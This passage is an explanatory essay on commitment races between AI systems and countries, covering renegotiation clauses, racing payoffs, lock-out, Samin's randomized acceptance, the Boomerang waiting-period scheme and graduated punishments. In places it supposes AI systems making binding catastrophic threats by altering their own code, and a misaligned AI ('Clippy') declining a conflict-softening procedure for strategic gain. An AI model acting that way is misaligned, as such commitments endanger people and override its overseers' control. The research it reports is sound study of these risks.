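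Kokotajlo calls these claims "weakly held" and isn't certain that the problem is big. One objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a drastic commitment simply by altering its code, and might have less of a reputation to protect. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make that commitment binding.

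### Two demands for 60%

In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% and clash because verification takes time. Suppose it takes a day, and each system commits at a random moment within a ten-day period. The chance that they commit within a day of each other, too close together for either to see the other's commitment first, is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. But systems that want to be first won't choose a random moment, and if both commit as soon as the period opens, they clash however short the delay. Faster verification therefore prevents some accidental clashes but doesn't remove the incentive to commit first.

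The table illustrates DiGiovanni's objection to a demand that its maker withdraws after a clash. It shows Bobbesia's payoffs against three commitments that Aliceland could make:

| Aliceland's commitment | Bobbesia settles for 40 | Bobbesia demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60, unconditionally | 40 | −50 |
| 60, withdrawn if they clash | 40 | 60 |
| 60, with matching clauses and a fallback worth 0 | 40 | 0 |

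If Bobbesia knows that Aliceland will withdraw, Bobbesia does best to demand 60. Aliceland then gets only 40, the same as if it had made no demand and taken what was left.

With a renegotiation clause, Aliceland keeps its demand, and Bobbesia gets less by clashing than by settling. But the clause is a weaker deterrent than war, because a clash leaves Bobbesia 40 worse off than settling, while war would leave it 90 worse off.

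### When racing pays

Suppose two countries are dividing 100 units. If both wait, they must hold long talks, which use up 20 units and leave each country with 40. If only one commits early, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit early, they clash. A country that waits therefore gets 40 whatever the other does.

Let *q* be the probability that the other country also commits early. If a clash means war, committing early is worth 60(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, which is more than 40 when *q* is below about 18%. If both countries have clauses with a fallback worth 0, it is worth 60(1 − *q*), which is more than 40 when *q* is below about 33%. If both countries hold the same belief about each other, the results are:

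| Each country's estimate of *q* | Without clauses | With clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18% | Both race, −50 each | Both race, 0 each |
| 18% to 33% | Both wait, 40 each | Both race, 0 each |
| Above 33% | Both wait, 40 each | Both wait, 40 each |

If the countries would have raced anyway, the clause leaves each of them 50 better off. In the middle range, it leads two patient countries to race, which leaves each of them 40 worse off.

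The clause doesn't help on average even if the countries' beliefs are accurate. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each races just often enough to leave the other indifferent between racing and waiting. This happens 18% of the time without clauses and 33% of the time with them, so the chance of a clash rises from about 3% to 11%. Each country's expected payoff is 40 in both cases, because waiting always yields 40. The extra racing uses up everything the countries gain from milder clashes. (In two other equilibria, one country always races and the other always waits, and the clause makes no difference.)

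A better fallback encourages more racing but makes racing less harmful. If the fallback is worth *F* to each country, racing is better than waiting when *q* is below 20/(60 − *F*), which is two thirds at *F* = 30. Once *F* reaches 40, racing is always better, but a clash is no worse than waiting. With a fair lottery worth 50, both countries race and each does better than if both had waited. The harmful fallbacks are those that are better than war but worse than waiting, including the Pareto meet minimum, which is worth 0 here.

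To avoid this problem, a country has to decide when to commit as if the clause didn't exist. A country with *q* at 25% would have waited without a clause, so it must also wait with one. The problem is moral hazard again, applied to the timing of a demand instead of its size. Participation independence doesn't solve it, because a country that hopes for a matching clause races whether or not the other side turns out to have one.

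Whether a procedure for softening conflict changed the timing of a demand is as hard to verify as whether it changed the size. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that declines to join such a procedure because it expects an aligned AI, Friendly, to demand more if Clippy joins. In a commitment race, Friendly would have to show that without the procedure it would have made the same demand and committed just as early.

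### When one side moves first

Suppose Aliceland wins the race by binding itself to demanding 60, with a clause attached, and Bobbesia verifies this before making any commitment. Bobbesia gets 40 by settling and at most 0 by clashing, so it settles. The clause applies only when the parties clash, so it does not affect Aliceland's advantage.

A generous fallback would reduce the advantage of committing first, which gives the first mover a reason not to offer one. Suppose Aliceland demands 80 out of 100 and includes a clause offering a fair lottery as the fallback. Bobbesia can accept the remaining 20, or it can add a matching clause, refuse the demand and expect 50 from the lottery. It does better by refusing, so Aliceland expects 50 instead of 80. If the fallback were worth 0, Bobbesia would accept the 20.

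This couldn't happen in the simultaneous game, because Bobbesia would have to choose its program before seeing Aliceland's. The proof of Proposition 2 takes Bobbesia's program as given. When Bobbesia moves second, the clause can change which program Bobbesia submits, so the proof does not cover this case.

DiGiovanni's unpublished work suggests that the core argument survives this change, though this needs a closer check. The one example, which has known payoffs, shows how it might but is far from a proof. In that example, a fallback at the Pareto meet minimum gives the second mover no more than total surrender would, so it doesn't make refusing better than settling.

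Moving first can also reveal private information. Suppose war is worth 20 to Aliceland if its army is strong and −50 if it is weak, and only Aliceland knows which. A strong Aliceland would not propose a fallback worth 0, so Bobbesia can infer from such a clause that Aliceland is weak. If the demand for 60 is binding, Bobbesia can't use this knowledge. But if Bobbesia suspects that Aliceland could still back out, it has more reason to hold out, and it may remember Aliceland's weakness in their next dispute. A weak Aliceland might therefore leave the clause out to pass as strong. The published theorems don't cover this case, because they assume complete information.

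### Commitments that rule out a later clause

A party that commits in a hurry may also leave itself no way to add a clause later. Suppose both countries have bound themselves to demand 60 and can't amend their commitments. When they discover the clash, both would want to add a fallback, since neither would have to lower its demand, but their commitments don't allow it.

DiGiovanni calls this implementation lock-out and distinguishes it from incentive lock-out, in which the parties could still adopt a safe Pareto improvement but no longer have a reason to. For example, surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Delay could also cause incentive lock-out if it is harder to give the parties a reason to adopt a clause once one side has moved. A developer might then have to commit to the clause early, which would itself add some time pressure.

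Lock-out can result from a rule that has nothing to do with bargaining. In DiGiovanni's example, developers worried about misalignment forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wipes out humanity, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

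If Aliceland is in a hurry, it could similarly bind itself to 60 but reserve the right to add a fallback later, provided that the fallback leaves the demand unchanged and gives Bobbesia no more than surrender would. These limits matter because Bobbesia could exploit a general right to reconsider as easily as a demand that Aliceland would drop after a clash.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but these systems or the people directing them might make a crude commitment before they do. It is unclear whether general progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and a single conflict could be catastrophic.

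In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni describes the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans to test current models for such mistakes. The tests will check whether models:

- make or recommend commitments that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for one;
- commit to a high-stakes decision without looking into such options, despite having the time and tools to do so;
- give wrong answers about what counts as a safe Pareto improvement after reading a definition;
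- treat questions that experts still dispute as settled.

The researchers plan to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to subagents. Later tests would use richer environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether models do better when given explanatory material. The agenda links to one preliminary example but gives no failure rates.

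DiGiovanni acknowledges that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of bargaining prompts, and that results from current models may not apply to future ones. Attempts to correct the failures could also have harmful side effects. For instance, a model that has learned to delay commitments might also delay adding a renegotiation clause. The tests therefore focus on narrow, unambiguous mistakes instead of a model's general style of bargaining. The Center also hopes to write a short checklist of risk factors for developers and AI systems to consult before they commit.

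### Would updateless agents race?

Some people think that sufficiently capable agents wouldn't race at all. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best under its initial beliefs, seems to have no reason to hurry. When it meets a threat, it can do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. If others can predict that it will refuse, they gain nothing by threatening it, however much it learns about them, so it can keep thinking and gathering information. A contribution to the online discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* similarly argues that commitment races come from faulty reasoning, in which agents treat accurate information about others as a hazard.

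In a 2023 essay, DiGiovanni accepts part of this. If two agents would clash only because one of them had never considered the other's idea of fairness, updatelessness could prevent the clash, and it might prevent the war in Kokotajlo's example. But if two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, daring is the better policy for a player who is initially more than five sixths sure that the other will swerve. If both are that sure, they crash, even though each has followed its policy.

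Capable agents might avoid this if they all reasoned alike. DiGiovanni doubts that they would, even if they shared a decision theory. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. They may also face high-stakes negotiations long before they are as capable as they could be.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But a moderate majority would prevent racing only if it also made unfair demands unprofitable. If nearly every country waited and then accepted 40, *q* would be close to zero and racing would be at its most profitable.

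### Giving in at random

Mikhail Samin's *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (2024) offers a way to do this without always fighting. Samin takes the basic idea from Yudkowsky's fiction and illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal.

Suppose the responder considers $5 fair but is offered $4. Samin's responder accepts with a probability just below five sixths, because always accepting would encourage low offers and always rejecting would waste the money. The proposer, who would keep $6, then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better with an even split. If the offer is $1, the responder accepts with a probability just below five ninths, so even this very unfair offer goes through more than half the time.

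The same rule works when a clash has a negative payoff. In Samin's version of Chicken, a player who dares gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 in a crash, and the fair payoff is 2. If the other player swerves 97% of the time, the player who dares expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the fair 2. In the Costly War game, a country that considers 50 fair could accept a demand for 60 with probability 90%. The other side would then expect 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 50 = 49. Since the response depends on the demand and not on its timing, Samin concludes that nobody gains by committing first.

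The rule is a large improvement on never giving in, and a country can adopt it without the other's help. It becomes harder to apply when the other side can return with a new offer. In the discussion below the post, Samin considers a responder who sometimes rejects an unfair first offer and then accepts only an even split. The proposer could ask for $9, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer $5 if refused, for an average of $7. Samin suggests rejecting every opening offer and applying the rule only to the final one, but it can be hard to know which offer is final.

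DiGiovanni had already answered an earlier version of this proposal, called "Fair Policy", in the 2023 essay. The policy works if everyone adopts it or if the other side chooses its demand in response to it. But an agent that commits early doesn't yet know how the other side will respond. Suppose Bobbesia believes that 95% of countries always yield to a demand for 60 and that the rest follow Samin's rule. The demand is worth 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 49 = 59.45 to Bobbesia, so it commits to demanding 60. If it then meets a country that follows the rule, there is a 10% chance of war. Bobbesia would have been better off asking that country for 50, but it has already committed.

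A commenter on Samin's post adds that a threatener and its target face the same choice. The target wants to fix its policy without regard to the threatener's, so that threatening it doesn't pay, and the threatener wants to fix its threat without regard to the target's policy, so that resisting doesn't pay. Some differences may favour the target, such as the chance for several targets to cooperate, but others may favour the threatener.

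Another commenter points out that a driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, so an aggressor might gain by acting like a boulder, or by sending a messenger with no authority to negotiate. Samin answers that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that someone set rolling to make it swerve. This policy is sensible if the agent can tell the two apart.

A country could use both Samin's rule and a renegotiation clause, but the clause lowers how often it can accept an demand for 60 before making that demand becomes profitable. If refusal leads to war, the country can accept up to 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. If refusal leads to a fallback worth 0, the limit is 5/6, or about 83%. The country has to refuse almost twice as often because each refusal does less harm to the other side. Its expected payoff at the limit still rises slightly, from about 31.8 to 33.3.

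### A waiting period before commitments bind

*Boomerang* (2023) proposes a shared system for making commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, that gives everyone time to reconsider. It works as follows:

1. Each commitment has a publication time, and becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period.
2. During that period, the party decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment. It submits the decision as a cryptographic hash, which fixes the decision without revealing it. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so a party can't credibly announce in advance that it will stand firm.
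3. A party can make its decision depend on another's only if its own commitment becomes binding later.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. If they crash, each gets −100. If only one dares, that player gets 10 and the one who swerves gets −20. The waiting period is one minute. At one second, Alice commits to daring. At two seconds, Bob does the same because he hasn't yet seen Alice's commitment. They would crash without the system, but with it both learn that Alice was first. Only Bob can make his decision conditional, so he submits "withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice keeps her commitment, and Bob swerves.

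A fourth rule lets the earlier party depend on a later commitment if both agree, so the players can improve on a hasty result. For example, Bob might notice that they could both stop, and offer to declare publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her one unit. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20.

In this example, *Boomerang* leads the parties to an agreement, whereas a renegotiation clause with a minimal fallback would only make their failure less harmful. It also doesn't require the parties to have foreseen what the other might do. However, it keeps the advantage of committing first, so the parties still race to publish. The system is designed to have one race at the start and none afterwards, but even that is difficult because a party that submits its hash very early hints that it intends to stand firm. The proposal suggests a minimum wait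 before anyone can submit a hash.

Getting everyone to use the system is the larger difficulty. A commenter objects that if Alice expects to be first, she would prefer a commitment that binds at once and would make it somewhere else. The proposal's author agrees that committing elsewhere may be too easy, but hopes that a widely used system could be so much cheaper and more credible that leaving it wouldn't be worthwhile. Parties might also get around the rules by announcing a decision publicly and having a trusted proxy submit the hash. If such a system existed, its waiting period would give parties a chance to add a renegotiation clause before a hasty demand became permanent.

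### Deciding before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, denies that agents have to hurry. It is mainly about agents in distant parts of the universe that bargain by simulating each other. Such an agent can avoid submitting to the other's commitment by making its own before it simulates the other, and it can think for as long as it likes before doing either. The post accepts that a simple agent that commits at once and never bends would win in a thought experiment. But it argues that a real agent like this would either be too stupid to have any power or be the creation of a smarter agent, with whom one should bargain instead.

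The two sides might still make incompatible commitments, so the post proposes punishments that grow with the size of the overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The first penalty cuts both from 50% to 49%. Each is now two points short, so both fall to 48%, then 47.5%, and settle at 47%. An overlap of two points destroys six points of the pie instead of all of it.

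Under the same rule, if two sides each demanded 60%, each would get 20%. If a clash were worth 20 in the racing example, racing would be worthwhile whenever *q* was below one half. Like a renegotiation clause, graduated punishments thus have the side effect of making it less risky to commit early.

The post's author withdrew part of the argument within days. On 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, citing the risk that an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately. On 16 April, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that refuses all unfair ultimatums could do better by making an exception for opponents who committed before they could have known about it. Giving in to such opponents doesn't seem to encourage them, since they had already committed. But if agents make this exception, committing early and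 in ignorance becomes an advantage, and the race may start again.

The author still thinks graduated punishments could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but one side can't achieve this alone. If Aliceland adopts graduated punishments but Bobbesia has bound itself to all-out war over any shortfall, a small overlap still leads to war.
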